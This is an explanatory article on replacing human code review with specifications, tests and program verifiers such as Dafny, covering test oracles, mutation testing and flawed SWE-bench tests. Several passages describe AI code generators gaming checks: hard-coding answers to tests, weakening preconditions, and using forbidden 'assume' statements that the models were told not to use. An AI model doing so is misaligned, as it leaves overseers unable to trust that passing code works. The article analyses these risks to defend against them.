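# Formal specifications and tests as the human contribution to AI code generation

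## What would people give the AI instead of reviewing its code?

A formal specification states precisely what a program must do, in a form that lets a machine check the program against it. Programmers have long used such statements, mostly as tests and, in a few high-assurance projects, as mathematical conditions with a proof that the code meets them. Large language models can write code faster than people can read it, so some computer scientists now propose that people specify what the program must do and have a machine check the code, instead of reading it themselves.

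The usual reason for not reviewing the AI's code is its volume. Anthropic used parallel AI agents to build a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. De Moura, who created the programming language and proof assistant Lean, writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that nobody was formally verifying the result. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the view of a workshop of computing researchers that AI now generates more code than people can audit, and that tired reviewers of very large changes miss the subtler faults.

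### Who supplies what

The *intent* is what the person wants the program to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *specification* is a machine-checkable statement of what the program must do, and the *specifier* is the person who writes or approves it. The *implementation* is the code that runs. A *checker* is any program that accepts or rejects an implementation against a specification, such as a test runner, type checker or program verifier. A program verifier tries to construct a *proof*, which is an argument that the code meets its specification on every permitted input, detailed enough for a machine to confirm each step.

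In ordinary code review, a person describes the task in prose and the AI writes the code. With no specification to check against, the person reads the code and judges whether it matches what they had in mind. The person can instead write tests and let the AI revise its code until they pass, or write a formal specification and require the AI to return code with a proof that it meets the specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, call this last approach *vericoding*. The name plays on "vibe coding", Andrej Karpathy's term for describing a program in ordinary language and accepting the generated code with little or no review.

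| | Person reviews the code | Person supplies tests | Person supplies a formal specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Person | Person | Person |
| Specification | None | Person, as a test suite | Person, as conditions on inputs and outputs |
| Implementation | AI | AI | AI |
| Proof | None | None | AI |
| What accepts or rejects the code | The person's reading | Test runner | Program verifier or type checker |
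| What the verdict covers | Whatever the reader notices | The inputs in the suite | Every permitted input |

If people write specifications and tests instead of reviewing the code, they lose a chance to notice faults that nobody thought to rule out beforehand, because a checker detects only violations of the specification or tests it is given.

Lean (2026), the project behind the language, reports that a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a C compression library, into Lean. The translation passed the library's test suite, and the AI proved a short theorem about it: for any data, any compression level and any output limit at least as large as the data, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. People can learn what the AI proved by reading that statement, without reading the translated library. But the theorem would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned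 their input unchanged. It does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the original or readable by other zlib programs, so evidence for those properties has to come from elsewhere, such as the tests.

### Correct with respect to what?

Let *S*(*x*, *y*) mean that *y* is an acceptable output for the input *x*. A program *p* meets the specification *S* if

for every permitted input *x*, *S*(*x*, *p*(*x*)) holds.

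In other words, *S* always allows the pair formed by the input and the program's output. *The Church Synthesis Problem with Parameters* (Rabinovich, 2007) uses the same condition to define when a program implements a specification. Because *S* is a relation, it may allow several outputs for one input, so different programs can be correct. The program may do anything on inputs outside the permitted range. Speed, memory use and effects on other systems count only if *S* includes them.

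In plain English, a specification for sorting a list of numbers would require that the output run from smallest to largest, and that it contain exactly the numbers in the input, each as many times as it occurs there. Neither condition restricts the method, so a fast algorithm and a slow one both qualify. Without the second condition, a program that always returned an empty list would be correct.

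The definition reflects the person's intent only through *S*, and only if *S* is *faithful*, meaning that it accepts exactly the behaviour the person intends. A specification is *too weak* if it accepts some wrong behaviour and *too strong* if it rejects some right behaviour.

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) shows the difference with a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], one user wants to keep a single copy of each number, [1,2,3,4], while another wants to remove every number that repeats, [1,3,4]. A typical model answers with one line of Python, `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, which keeps the first copy of each number. This program is correct on every list if *S* describes the first user's wish, and a proof could confirm that, but it fails on [1,2,3,2,4] if *S* describes the second user's wish.

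Lahiri writes the second reading as two conditions: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. These correctly reject [1,2,3,4], but they also accept [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4], because neither condition restricts order or forbids the result from repeating a number. The specification is still too weak for a user who expects only [1,3,4]. Requiring each number in the result to be larger than the one before it would rule out both outputs, but it would be too strong for a user who wants the original order kept, since it would reject [3,1] for the input [3,1].

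Proving a program correct does not reveal such mismatches. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of the programs that models had proved correct. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In these cases the proofs were valid, but for a different task from the one the benchmark's makers intended.

### From a single test to a full statement

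Specifications differ in how much they require and how a machine checks them. The smallest is a single test, such as one requiring that the input [1,2,3,2,4] return [1,3,4]. This test settles which meaning of "remove duplicates" the user intended, and a test runner can check it in any mainstream language, but it doesn't specify the output for any other list. A property-based test states a condition that should hold generally, such as "the output is in order", and a testing tool checks it on thousands of random inputs.

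A *contract* pairs a precondition, which the caller guarantees, with a postcondition, which the code guarantees in return. A programmer can write both as executable checks that the program evaluates each time it runs. These checks slow the program somewhat and report a violation only when one occurs. In languages such as Dafny and Verus, contracts can also cover all elements of a list or all possible inputs, and a program verifier tries to prove that they hold before the program runs.

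People could also give the AI types that its code must satisfy. A *dependent type* can refer to values, so the type of a matrix multiplication function can require the first matrix to have as many columns as the second has rows. The type checker then rejects code that breaks this rule.

Lahiri places specialised languages at the far end. A specification in one of these languages is complete enough to generate the program. In 3DGen, a system from his group at Microsoft Research, AI agents turn the prose of internet standards into formal descriptions of data formats, and a compiler then produces C or Rust parsers that provably match those descriptions. The group has done this for 20 network formats.

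How many inputs a check covers is separate from how tightly a specification restricts the output. A verifier can prove a statement for every possible input even if the statement hardly restricts the output, while a single test can specify the exact output for one input. Lahiri therefore treats the levels as complementary and suggests using tests to find out whether a postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones.

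### Sixty years of program synthesis

The idea of deriving a program from a statement of its purpose is decades older than language models. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for a procedure to determine whether any circuit satisfies a given logical specification relating a stream of inputs to a stream of outputs. J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved the problem in 1969 for one class of logical formulas. Rabinovich explains the result as a game. An opponent chooses an input bit, the machine responds with an output bit, and they continue forever. The machine wins if the two streams together satisfy the specification. One side always has a winning strategy, and an algorithm can determine which. If it is the machine, its strategy is a program that satisfies the specification.

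Limited expressiveness and long running times restricted the method. Adding ordinary addition to the logic makes it undecidable, so no algorithm can settle the truth of all its statements. Another specification language, linear temporal logic, describes how a system behaves over time. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that the worst-case running time of synthesis from it grows as an exponential of an exponential. *Finite LTL Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete* (2016) improves on this result only for specifications of finite runs.

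Deductive synthesis instead derives a program from a proof. Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, wrote a specification as "find *z* such that *R*(*a*, *z*), where *P*(*a*)", with *P* describing the legal inputs and *R* the required relation between input and output. To obtain a program, one proves that a suitable *z* exists for every legal *a*. The proof has to be constructive, meaning it must show how to find *z*.

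One of their examples is the integer square root, where the task is to find, for a given whole number *n*, a *z* such that *z*² ≤ *n* < (*z*+1)². A proof by induction shows that such a *z* always exists. For *n* = 0 the answer is 0. If *z* is the answer for *n*, then the answer for *n*+1 is *z*+1 when *n*+1 equals (*z*+1)², and *z* otherwise. Read as instructions, that proof is a slow but correct program. Manna and Waldinger described sorting by the two conditions given above, that the output is in order and that it is a rearrangement of the input. Their 1978 system was a set of rules on paper, with no working implementation and no strategy for choosing which rule to apply next.

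In 2021, OpenAI's Codex showed that a language model could write syntactically correct code from a prose request instead of a formal specification, but with no guarantee that the code was correct. Early tools suggested a line or a small block at a time, and the programmer reviewed each suggestion. Later agents wrote and tested whole features by themselves, and with vibe coding, people often stopped reviewing the code. Vericoding brings back the formal specification, but instead of deriving code from it systematically, the model guesses the code and its proof together, and a checker rejects them if the proof does not hold.

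### The proposal and the doubts

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (December 2025) argued that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering, mainly by lowering its cost. The operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. For most software, bugs cost less than such a proof. Models were learning to write proofs but still needed a specialist to guide them, and Kleppmann expected full automation within a few years. A model's tendency to invent things does little harm in this work because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. People could then ignore the generated code, as they already ignore the machine code that a compiler produces.

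Three months earlier, Bursuc and colleagues had imagined much the same future, with people writing only specifications. They offered some evidence that models could do the rest. On their benchmark, at least one of the models they tried solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny and 27% of those in Lean. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) presents formal methods as a way to oversee AI, and says they have come within practical reach over the previous five years.

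People still have to write the specification. Kleppmann concedes that the difficulty moves there, and adds that writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. That is true, but he wants to replace code review, and he does not compare writing a specification with reviewing code.

Lahiri sees the specification as the main problem. He calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*, and argues that AI widens it by producing code in bulk and code that looks right when it is not. He wants AI to help write the specification too, by drafting tests or conditions that the user approves or rejects. His approach still needs the user, because only the user can settle whether a specification is right.

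Specifications may be as hard to get right as code. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on the site of Imperial College London's computing department, argues that the formal specification for a messy real-world application is often harder and longer to write than the application itself. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), from Haskell for all, disputes that specification documents are simpler than the code. An AI could also exploit any gaps in the specification, returning code that satisfies the checker but does not do the job.

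## What does a test suite tell an AI to do?

A test suite is the specification that most programmers already write. In its simplest form, it is a finite list of pairs, (*x*₁, *y*₁) up to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), each giving an input and its expected output. A program *p* passes if *p*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every pair. The suite does not constrain the program's output on any other input, so it is too weak a specification for any program that has to handle inputs outside the list.

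Take three tests for a function that sorts numbers:

```python
assert my_sort([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]
assert my_sort([]) == []
assert my_sort([5, -1]) == [-1, 5]
```

This function passes all of them:

```python
def my_sort(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))
```

Python's `set` discards repeated numbers, so the function turns [2,2,1] into [1,2]. A programmer could easily make this mistake, and the function passes all three tests because none of them contains a repeated number. A lookup table that stores the three answers would also pass, whether it returns an empty list, [0] or anything else for other inputs. A fourth test requiring [1,2,2] for the input [2,2,1] would reject the function that uses `set`, but a table with four entries would pass.

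A suite can also be too strong. Suppose the task is to sort people by age, and two of them are 30. The specifier may not care which comes first, but a test that requires one exact output rejects the other order.

### How many passes are enough?

Suppose a program gives wrong outputs on a fraction *e* of the inputs it will meet in use. A test on one of those inputs, drawn at random, misses the fault with probability 1 − *e*. The program therefore passes *n* independent random tests with probability

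(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

A program that fails on 1% of inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 tests chosen independently at random. After about 300 passes without a failure, a tester can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of *e* or more takes roughly 3/*e* passes, so ruling out one failure in a million takes about three million.

The calculation assumes that the test inputs resemble the inputs the function will receive in use. Only about one in 22 million random lists of ten whole numbers between one and a billion contains a repeat, so the function that drops repeats would almost certainly pass 300 such tests. It would fail almost every time on a list of the ages of thirty children in one school class.

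The calculation also assumes that nobody used the tests to choose the program. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 different programs, each of which fails on 1% of inputs, and a person keeps one that passes all 299 tests. On average, about 50 of the programs will pass, and whichever one the person keeps will be faulty. A longer suite would help if the programs existed before anyone drew the tests. With 986 tests, there is less than a 5% chance that any of the 1,000 programs passes them all.

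A coding agent usually reads the test failures and rewrites its program until they disappear. It may correct its method, or it may add a special case for each failed input until it has built a lookup table. Passing the same tests does not show which it did, however many tests there are, even if the model did not try to cheat. To find out, the tester needs inputs that the AI did not have while writing the program, and new ones if the AI revises the program after seeing the results.

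### Properties instead of examples

Property-based testing makes new inputs easy to produce, because a tool generates them at random. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) described such a tool for Haskell, and the Hypothesis library does the same job for Python. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) divides a property-based test into a *generator*, which produces the inputs, and an *oracle*, which checks whether the program's output is acceptable.

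In Hypothesis, the two conditions that define sorting look like this:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sort(xs):
    ys = my_sort(list(xs))
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
```

The top line is the generator, which produces lists of whole numbers. For each list, the test runs the function, then checks the order of the result, then its contents. The test gives the function a copy of the list, because a function that emptied the original and returned it would otherwise satisfy both assertions. When an assertion fails, Hypothesis looks for smaller inputs that still fail. For the function that drops repeats, it would end up with something like [0,0], which lets a programmer see the fault immediately.

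Only a correct sort satisfies both assertions on every list. The second is easy to leave out, and the sorting example in *The Specification Spectrum* omits it. Even when a property captures the intended behavior, Hypothesis tests it on only 100 inputs by default. If the draws were independent, a program that failed on 1% of the generated lists would pass a run 37% of the time.

For many programs, the generator is harder to write than the property. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a function in JAX, a machine-learning library, that averages values over groups of devices. Each device must belong to exactly one group, and a random list of groups rarely meets this requirement. Their AI-written generator instead gives each device a random label and groups devices by label. A generator that produces invalid inputs causes false alarms, and one that covers too narrow a range of inputs misses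 faults outside that range.

Sometimes a specifier can't state the right output but knows how two outputs should relate. Reversing a list before sorting it should not change the result, and adding a filter to a database search should not produce more rows. *Metamorphic testing* checks such relations, so it needs no expected output, but a relation can be very weak. For example, a function that always returns an empty list passes the reversal test.

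*Differential testing* runs the AI's program and a reference program on the same inputs and compares their outputs. The reference can be slow, so a textbook sorting method can be used to test a faster one. When an AI ports existing software to another language, the old version can serve as the reference. The comparison can miss mistakes that both programs share, and if only the reference is wrong, it rejects the correct program.

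### Who decides what the right output is?

A computer can generate millions of test inputs, but someone or something still has to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Barr, Harman and colleagues call this the *test oracle problem* in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. A person has to judge the outputs if there is no reference program or formal statement to check them against. An AI could supply the expected outputs, but if the same model writes both the code and the tests, it may misread the request the same way twice, so that incorrect code passes every test.

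TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, is designed to ask the user as little as possible. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. In one example, the request was to find the shared elements of two lists. If the user rejects [2,2] as the output for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], the result should not repeat elements, so TiCoder discards the candidates that repeat them.

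Some of these answers can come from documentation instead of a person. Naziri and colleagues had AI models write property-based tests for ten widely used programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the GCC compiler. For 78% of the tests, the property being tested was stated in the documentation. The team filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 matched bugs that other people had reported independently. Of the other 136, maintainers had confirmed 65, rejected 3, and not yet answered the rest.

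These results suggest that models can find valid properties in mature, documented software, but a new program has no documentation until someone writes down what it should do. The maintainers also had to decide which reports described real bugs, and false alarms can be common. Naziri and colleagues report that in an earlier evaluation of one of the tools, its developers reviewed 50 of its alarms and judged 28 to be real bugs.

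### Testing the tests

A specifier would like to know whether a suite is strong enough before giving it to an AI. Programmers often measure *coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. But a test can run a line without checking what the line does. The single test on [3,1,2] runs every line of the function that drops repeats, but it can't reveal that behavior because the list has no repeats.

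*Mutation testing* measures how well a suite catches faults. A tool makes many copies of a correct program and puts one small fault in each, for example by changing < to ≤. The tests "kill" a copy if at least one fails on it, and the suite's score is the share of copies killed. The surviving copies show which faults the tests miss. For example, a copy of a sorting program that dropped repeats would survive the three tests above, and the specifier could then add a test with a repeated number.

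No fair test can kill a copy whose change doesn't affect the program's behaviour, so someone has to find such copies and leave them out of the score. A specifier who is waiting for an AI to write the program also has no correct version to start from. They can use wrong programs from other AI models instead, and a 2023 experiment suggests that these reveal a suite's weaknesses better than artificial faults do.

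In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues studied HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 handwritten tests each. Their tool, EvalPlus, prompted ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per task, randomly altered them to make about 1,000 more, and ran a reference solution to get the expected outputs. For 83 of the tasks, the researchers also wrote preconditions so that no program would fail because of an invalid input. The average rose to 764.1 tests per task, and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%.

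ChatGPT wrote a program that was supposed to return the elements common to two lists in sorted order. The program passed the original tests, but it sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which does not preserve order. The original inputs were too simple to expose the mistake, but using [6,8,1] for both lists exposed it.

Liu and colleagues then tried to get the same effect with far fewer tests. They kept the original suite and added only the generated tests that improved it by a particular measure.

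| Tests | Average per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Original, plus tests that reach more branches | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Original, plus tests that kill more artificial faults | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Original, plus tests that catch other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All generated tests | 764.1 | 76.2% |

About four extra tests per task, chosen because they had exposed other models' mistakes, caught most of the errors that 750 did. This set was slightly larger than the sets chosen using branch coverage or artificial faults, which may partly explain why it did better. The models are long out of date, but someone specifying a task today could use the same method by collecting several attempts at it and writing tests for the mistakes in them.

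Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the reference solutions, 11% of the total. One was supposed to recognise valid dates but rejected 31 December 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets. None of the original tests revealed the error.

### Tests borrowed from real projects

Most software already has tests, and SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses them to grade AI. Each task gives the model a bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project, along with the code from before the developers addressed it. The model changes the code without seeing the tests. The grader then runs the tests that failed before the developers' own change and passed after it, as well as older tests that should still pass. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three to each task, and in August 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

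Many of the remaining tests were too strong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the task description for at least 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task description didn't mention. One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the developers chose for their own fix, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one task describes only one of three bugs that the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed together,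 but its tests cover all three.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks the auditors picked, which were difficult for o3. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, before counting any faults in the tasks that o3 solved. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were invalid, and thought that a looser standard would bring the share nearer to 5%. The estimates depend partly on how much an experienced programmer should be able to infer from a project's conventions.

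OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* says that people added written requirements to each task and checked that the tests were relevant. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) objects that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody outside the company can check them or recalculate the scores.

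The best score on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, that model must have passed some of the broken ones. Some have tests that incomplete solutions can pass. On others, a model may have filled in missing details from its training data. OpenAI saw this on SWE-bench Verified, where the tests for one task in Django, a web framework, required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included the detail that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

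Overly strict tests are less of a problem when a developer shows them to the AI than when they are hidden. An AI that could read the pylint tests would name its function `get_annotation`. Letting the AI read weak tests doesn't make them stronger, and it may do more harm, because the AI can write code to satisfy only what they check.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for weak tests in SWE-bench Verified by adapting mutation testing. They had a model write plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to reject them. They ran the stronger suites on 11,041 solutions from 30 leading coding agents. All of these solutions had passed the original tests, but the stronger suites rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

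The size of that fall depends on whether the new tests are fair. Yu and colleagues loosened tests that rejected correct alternatives to make them fairer, but they let three AI models decide by vote which alternatives were correct. Extra tests from an earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), had lowered the same agent's score by only one point. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, 25 solutions fail because they do not convert a numeric database password to text. The request, as they summarise it, does not mention such passwords, so OpenAI's auditors might have objected that the new test checks something the task never asked for.

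*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives a clearer example of a weak test. The task is to change how Django's `escape` function handles special characters, and the original test checks only that function's output. A solution can pass without a necessary change to `urlize`, which turns web addresses into links.

OpenAI attributes the overly strict tests to their original purpose. Developers wrote them to check one particular change and had no reason to allow for other ways of making that change. This also helps explain the weak tests, since a developer who has already made the change to `urlize` may see no need for a test that fails without it.

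People can repair such tests once they have seen correct solutions fail. In *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark covering less common programming languages, one task required a program to accept descriptions in a new text format as well as the old one. The tests also required the program to convert old descriptions to the new format, as the developers' fix did. Claude Opus 5.5 produced three solutions that accepted both formats without converting, and all three failed. *Longtail-SWE* then kept the test for the new format and relaxed the rest, and the same three solutions passed.

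## How does a contract become a yes or no from a program verifier?

A test runner executes the program, whereas a program verifier reasons about its text. The verifier turns the code and its contract into a set of logical statements and accepts the code if it can prove all of them. The method comes from Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, who adapted an earlier technique of Robert Floyd's for flowcharts. Its basic statement is now called a *Hoare triple*:

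{*P*} *c* {*Q*}

Here *P* is the precondition, *c* is a piece of code and *Q* is the postcondition. The triple means that if *P* is true before *c* runs, and *c* finishes, then *Q* is true afterwards. For example, the code *x* := *x* + 1 adds 1 to *x*, so {*x* ≥ 0} *x* := *x* + 1 {*x* ≥ 1} is true. But {*x* ≥ 0} *x* := *x* − 1 {*x* ≥ 0} is false, because *x* might start at 0.

### Working backwards through the code

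A verifier can start from the postcondition and calculate what must hold before each statement. For an assignment, it replaces the variable in the postcondition with the expression that the variable receives:

{*Q* with *e* in place of *x*} *x* := *e* {*Q*}

Suppose *y* > 10 must hold after the assignment *y* := 2*x*. Substituting 2*x* for *y* gives 2*x* > 10, so *x* > 5 must hold before the assignment.

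When one statement follows another, the condition needed before the later one becomes the goal for the earlier one:

if {*P*} *c*₁ {*R*} and {*R*} *c*₂ {*Q*}, then {*P*} *c*₁; *c*₂ {*Q*}.

If *x* := *x* + 3 comes before *y* := 2*x*, it must make *x* > 5 true for *y* > 10 to hold at the end. Substituting *x* + 3 for *x* gives *x* + 3 > 5, or *x* > 2. This is the *weakest precondition*, the least demanding condition that guarantees *y* > 10 at the end. If the contract's precondition is *x* ≥ 10, the verifier must prove that *x* ≥ 10 implies *x* > 2. A statement that the verifier must prove is called a *verification condition*, or an obligation. An `if` statement produces obligations for both branches.

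Loops are harder, because the verifier doesn't know how many passes to work back through. Someone has to supply a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before and after every pass. If *b* is the condition that keeps the loop running and *I* is the invariant, the rule is:

if {*I* and *b*} *body* {*I*}, then {*I*} while *b* do *body* {*I* and not *b*}.

A proof about a single pass therefore covers any number of passes. After the loop, the verifier's only information about the variables the loop changed is that *I* is true and *b* is false.

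Hoare's example divides *x* by *y* through repeated subtraction. The remainder *r* starts at *x* and the quotient *q* at 0, and each pass subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. The invariant is *x* = *r* + *yq*. The loop stops when *r* is less than *y*, and *q* and *r* are then the answer. Hoare proved this for all non-negative whole numbers, but if *y* is 0, the loop runs forever, because subtracting 0 never makes *r* smaller. The triple is still true, since it only describes what happens if the code finishes, and Hoare acknowledged that his rules could not prove that a program finishes. To rule out such loops, Dafny also requires a *termination measure*, which Dafny's *Termination* defines as a value that gets smaller on every pass and cannot decrease forever.

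### Finding the largest number in a list

The Dafny method below returns the largest number in a list. It adapts a program that finds the smallest number, from the University of Maryland course notes *Arrays*.

```dafny
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures m in a
{
  m := a[0];
  var n := 1;
  while n < |a|
    invariant 1 <= n <= |a|
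    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < n ==> a[i] <= m
    invariant m in a
    decreases |a| - n
  {
    if a[n] > m { m := a[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The contract consists of the `requires` line, which is the precondition, and the two `ensures` lines, which together are the postcondition. `|a|` is the length of the list, and `a[0]` is its first element. The postcondition is that no element is larger than `m` and that `m` is in the list. Without `m in a`, the method could return 1,000 for [3,7,5]. If the postcondition were only `m in a`, the method could always return the first element.

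The variable `n` counts the elements that the method has examined. The invariants say that `n` stays between 1 and the length of the list, that `m` is at least as large as each of the first `n` elements, and that `m` is in the list. The `decreases` line gives the termination measure, although Dafny can work out one this simple by itself. The verifier then has four things to prove about the loop:

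- The invariants are true on entry. At that point `n` is 1 and `m` is `a[0]`. The list is not empty, so 1 is no more than its length. The only element examined so far is `a[0]`, which is equal to `m` and is in the list.
- Each pass preserves the invariants. If `a[n]` is larger than `m`, it becomes the new `m`, and it is larger than every earlier element because the old `m` was at least as large as all of them. Otherwise `m` stays the same and is already at least as large as `a[n]`. Either way, `m` is in the list and is at least as large as the first `n` + 1 elements.
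- The invariants imply the postcondition at exit. The loop ends when `n` is no longer less than the length, and the invariant says it is never more, so the two are equal. "The first `n` elements" are now the whole list.
- The loop terminates. Each pass reduces `|a| - n` by 1, and the invariant keeps it from falling below 0.

Dafny also has to prove that `a[0]` and `a[n]` exist whenever the code reads them. Without the precondition, it would reject `a[0]`, because an empty list has no first element.

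On the list [3,7,5], the loop makes two passes:

| Moment | `n` | `m` | Elements examined | `|a| - n` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After one pass | 2 | 7 | 3, 7 | 1 |
| After two passes | 3 | 7 | 3, 7, 5 | 0 |

The verifier analyzes the method without running it on any list. Its proof treats `a`, `m` and `n` as unknowns, so it covers every non-empty list.

### Sending the obligations to a solver

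*From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dafny checks a program against its contract. Dafny translates the program into an intermediate language called Boogie, derives logical formulas from the translation, and passes them to Z3, an *SMT solver* (short for satisfiability modulo theories). An SMT solver searches for values that make a formula true and has built-in rules for things like arithmetic.

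The verifier uses the solver to look for a counterexample, a set of values that makes the assumptions true and the conclusion false. If the solver shows that none exists, it has proved the obligation. Suppose an AI had written `a[n] < m` in `Max` instead of `a[n] > m`. The solver could then find the list [3,1] with `n` = 1 and `m` = 3. All the invariants hold for these values, but the next pass would set `m` to 1, which is less than the first element.

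To keep the formulas manageable, Dafny verifies each method separately. When one method calls another, the verifier uses only the called method's contract, not its code. The official Dafny guide gives the example of a method `Abs` that correctly computes absolute values, but its contract guarantees only that the result is not negative. Dafny can't prove that `Abs(3)` is 3, because a method that always returned 0 would satisfy the same contract. The writer has to strengthen the postcondition before Dafny can prove that a caller gets the right answer.

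A failed proof of another method may therefore reveal a weak contract on an internal method. The contract on the outermost method gets no such check, because no verified code depends on it.

### Sorting, with and without the second clause

In Dafny, the two conditions that define sorting become this contract:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
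  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

The line with `i` and `j` sets the condition on order. The other line uses a *multiset*, which records how many times each element occurs but not their order, so [1,0,0] and [0,0,1] have the same multiset. Dafny (2023) uses this type to define a permutation in a worked interview problem.

If the specifier leaves out the multiset line, Dafny will accept this program:

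```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The assignment rule replaces `b` with the empty list, which turns the postcondition into a claim about all positions `i` and `j` with 0 ≤ `i` < `j` < 0. No such positions exist, so the claim is true and the proof is valid for every input. If the multiset line were restored, the verifier would also have to prove that every input has the same multiset as the empty list, which is false for [1].

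A method that sorts an array in place, like those in the University of Maryland's notes, can't shorten the array. But without the multiset line in its contract, it could overwrite every element with 0 and still meet the contract.

Published benchmarks contain contracts as weak as this. In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined a task from the vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues in which the program must return the length of the longest increasing subsequence of an array. The Dafny contract requires only that the answer lie between 0 and the length of the array, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. Zhao and colleagues' contract requires that the array have an increasing subsequence of the returned length and none longer.

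### Which parts does a person have to read?

Besides the code, the AI can write the invariants, the termination measures and any *lemmas*, which are intermediate facts with their own proofs.

| Part | Written by | Does a person have to read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition and postcondition | Specifier | Yes |
| Definitions used in them | Specifier | Yes |
| Code | AI | Only for matters outside the contract, such as speed |
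| Invariants and termination measures | AI | No |
| Lemmas with proofs | AI | No |
| Unproved assumptions | Nobody, ideally | Yes |

Nobody has to read the loop invariants, because a bad one can't get wrong code accepted. The proof fails at loop entry or during an iteration if the invariant is false, and at loop exit if it is true but too weak. The same goes for lemmas, since the verifier checks their proofs too.

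The definitions a contract uses can be as important as the contract. A postcondition might be `Sorted(b)`, with `Sorted` defined elsewhere in the file. If an AI wrote that definition and made it true of every list, the postcondition would look right, but any list would satisfy it.

People need to check the preconditions because a stricter one makes the code easier to prove correct. The Dafny guide has a method that returns *x* + *y* as `more` and *x* − *y* as `less`, with a postcondition that *x* lies strictly between them. Dafny rejects the method because *y* might be zero or negative. The guide fixes this by adding the precondition 0 < *y*. An AI allowed to edit the contract could make the same change to get its code accepted, even if the specifier needed the method to handle negative values of *y*. A precondition that no input satisfies would let any code pass.

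Yu and Martins (2026), in *Diversifying to Verify*, deal with this by freezing the contract. Their system uses Why3, another program verifier, and has an AI write a contract from a prose description and some examples. Once the contract is consistent with the examples, the AI can change the code and the proof hints but not the contract. Yu and Martins acknowledge that this does not show the frozen contract was right.

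Freezing the contract also does not prevent unproved assumptions. Dafny's `assume` statement tells the verifier to take a fact as given, and Dafny treats a lemma without a proof the same way. Assuming a contradiction makes everything provable. Zhao and colleagues told the models not to use such statements, but some models did anyway. A simple text search can find most of them, so a person need not read the whole program.

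### When a rejection doesn't mean the code is wrong

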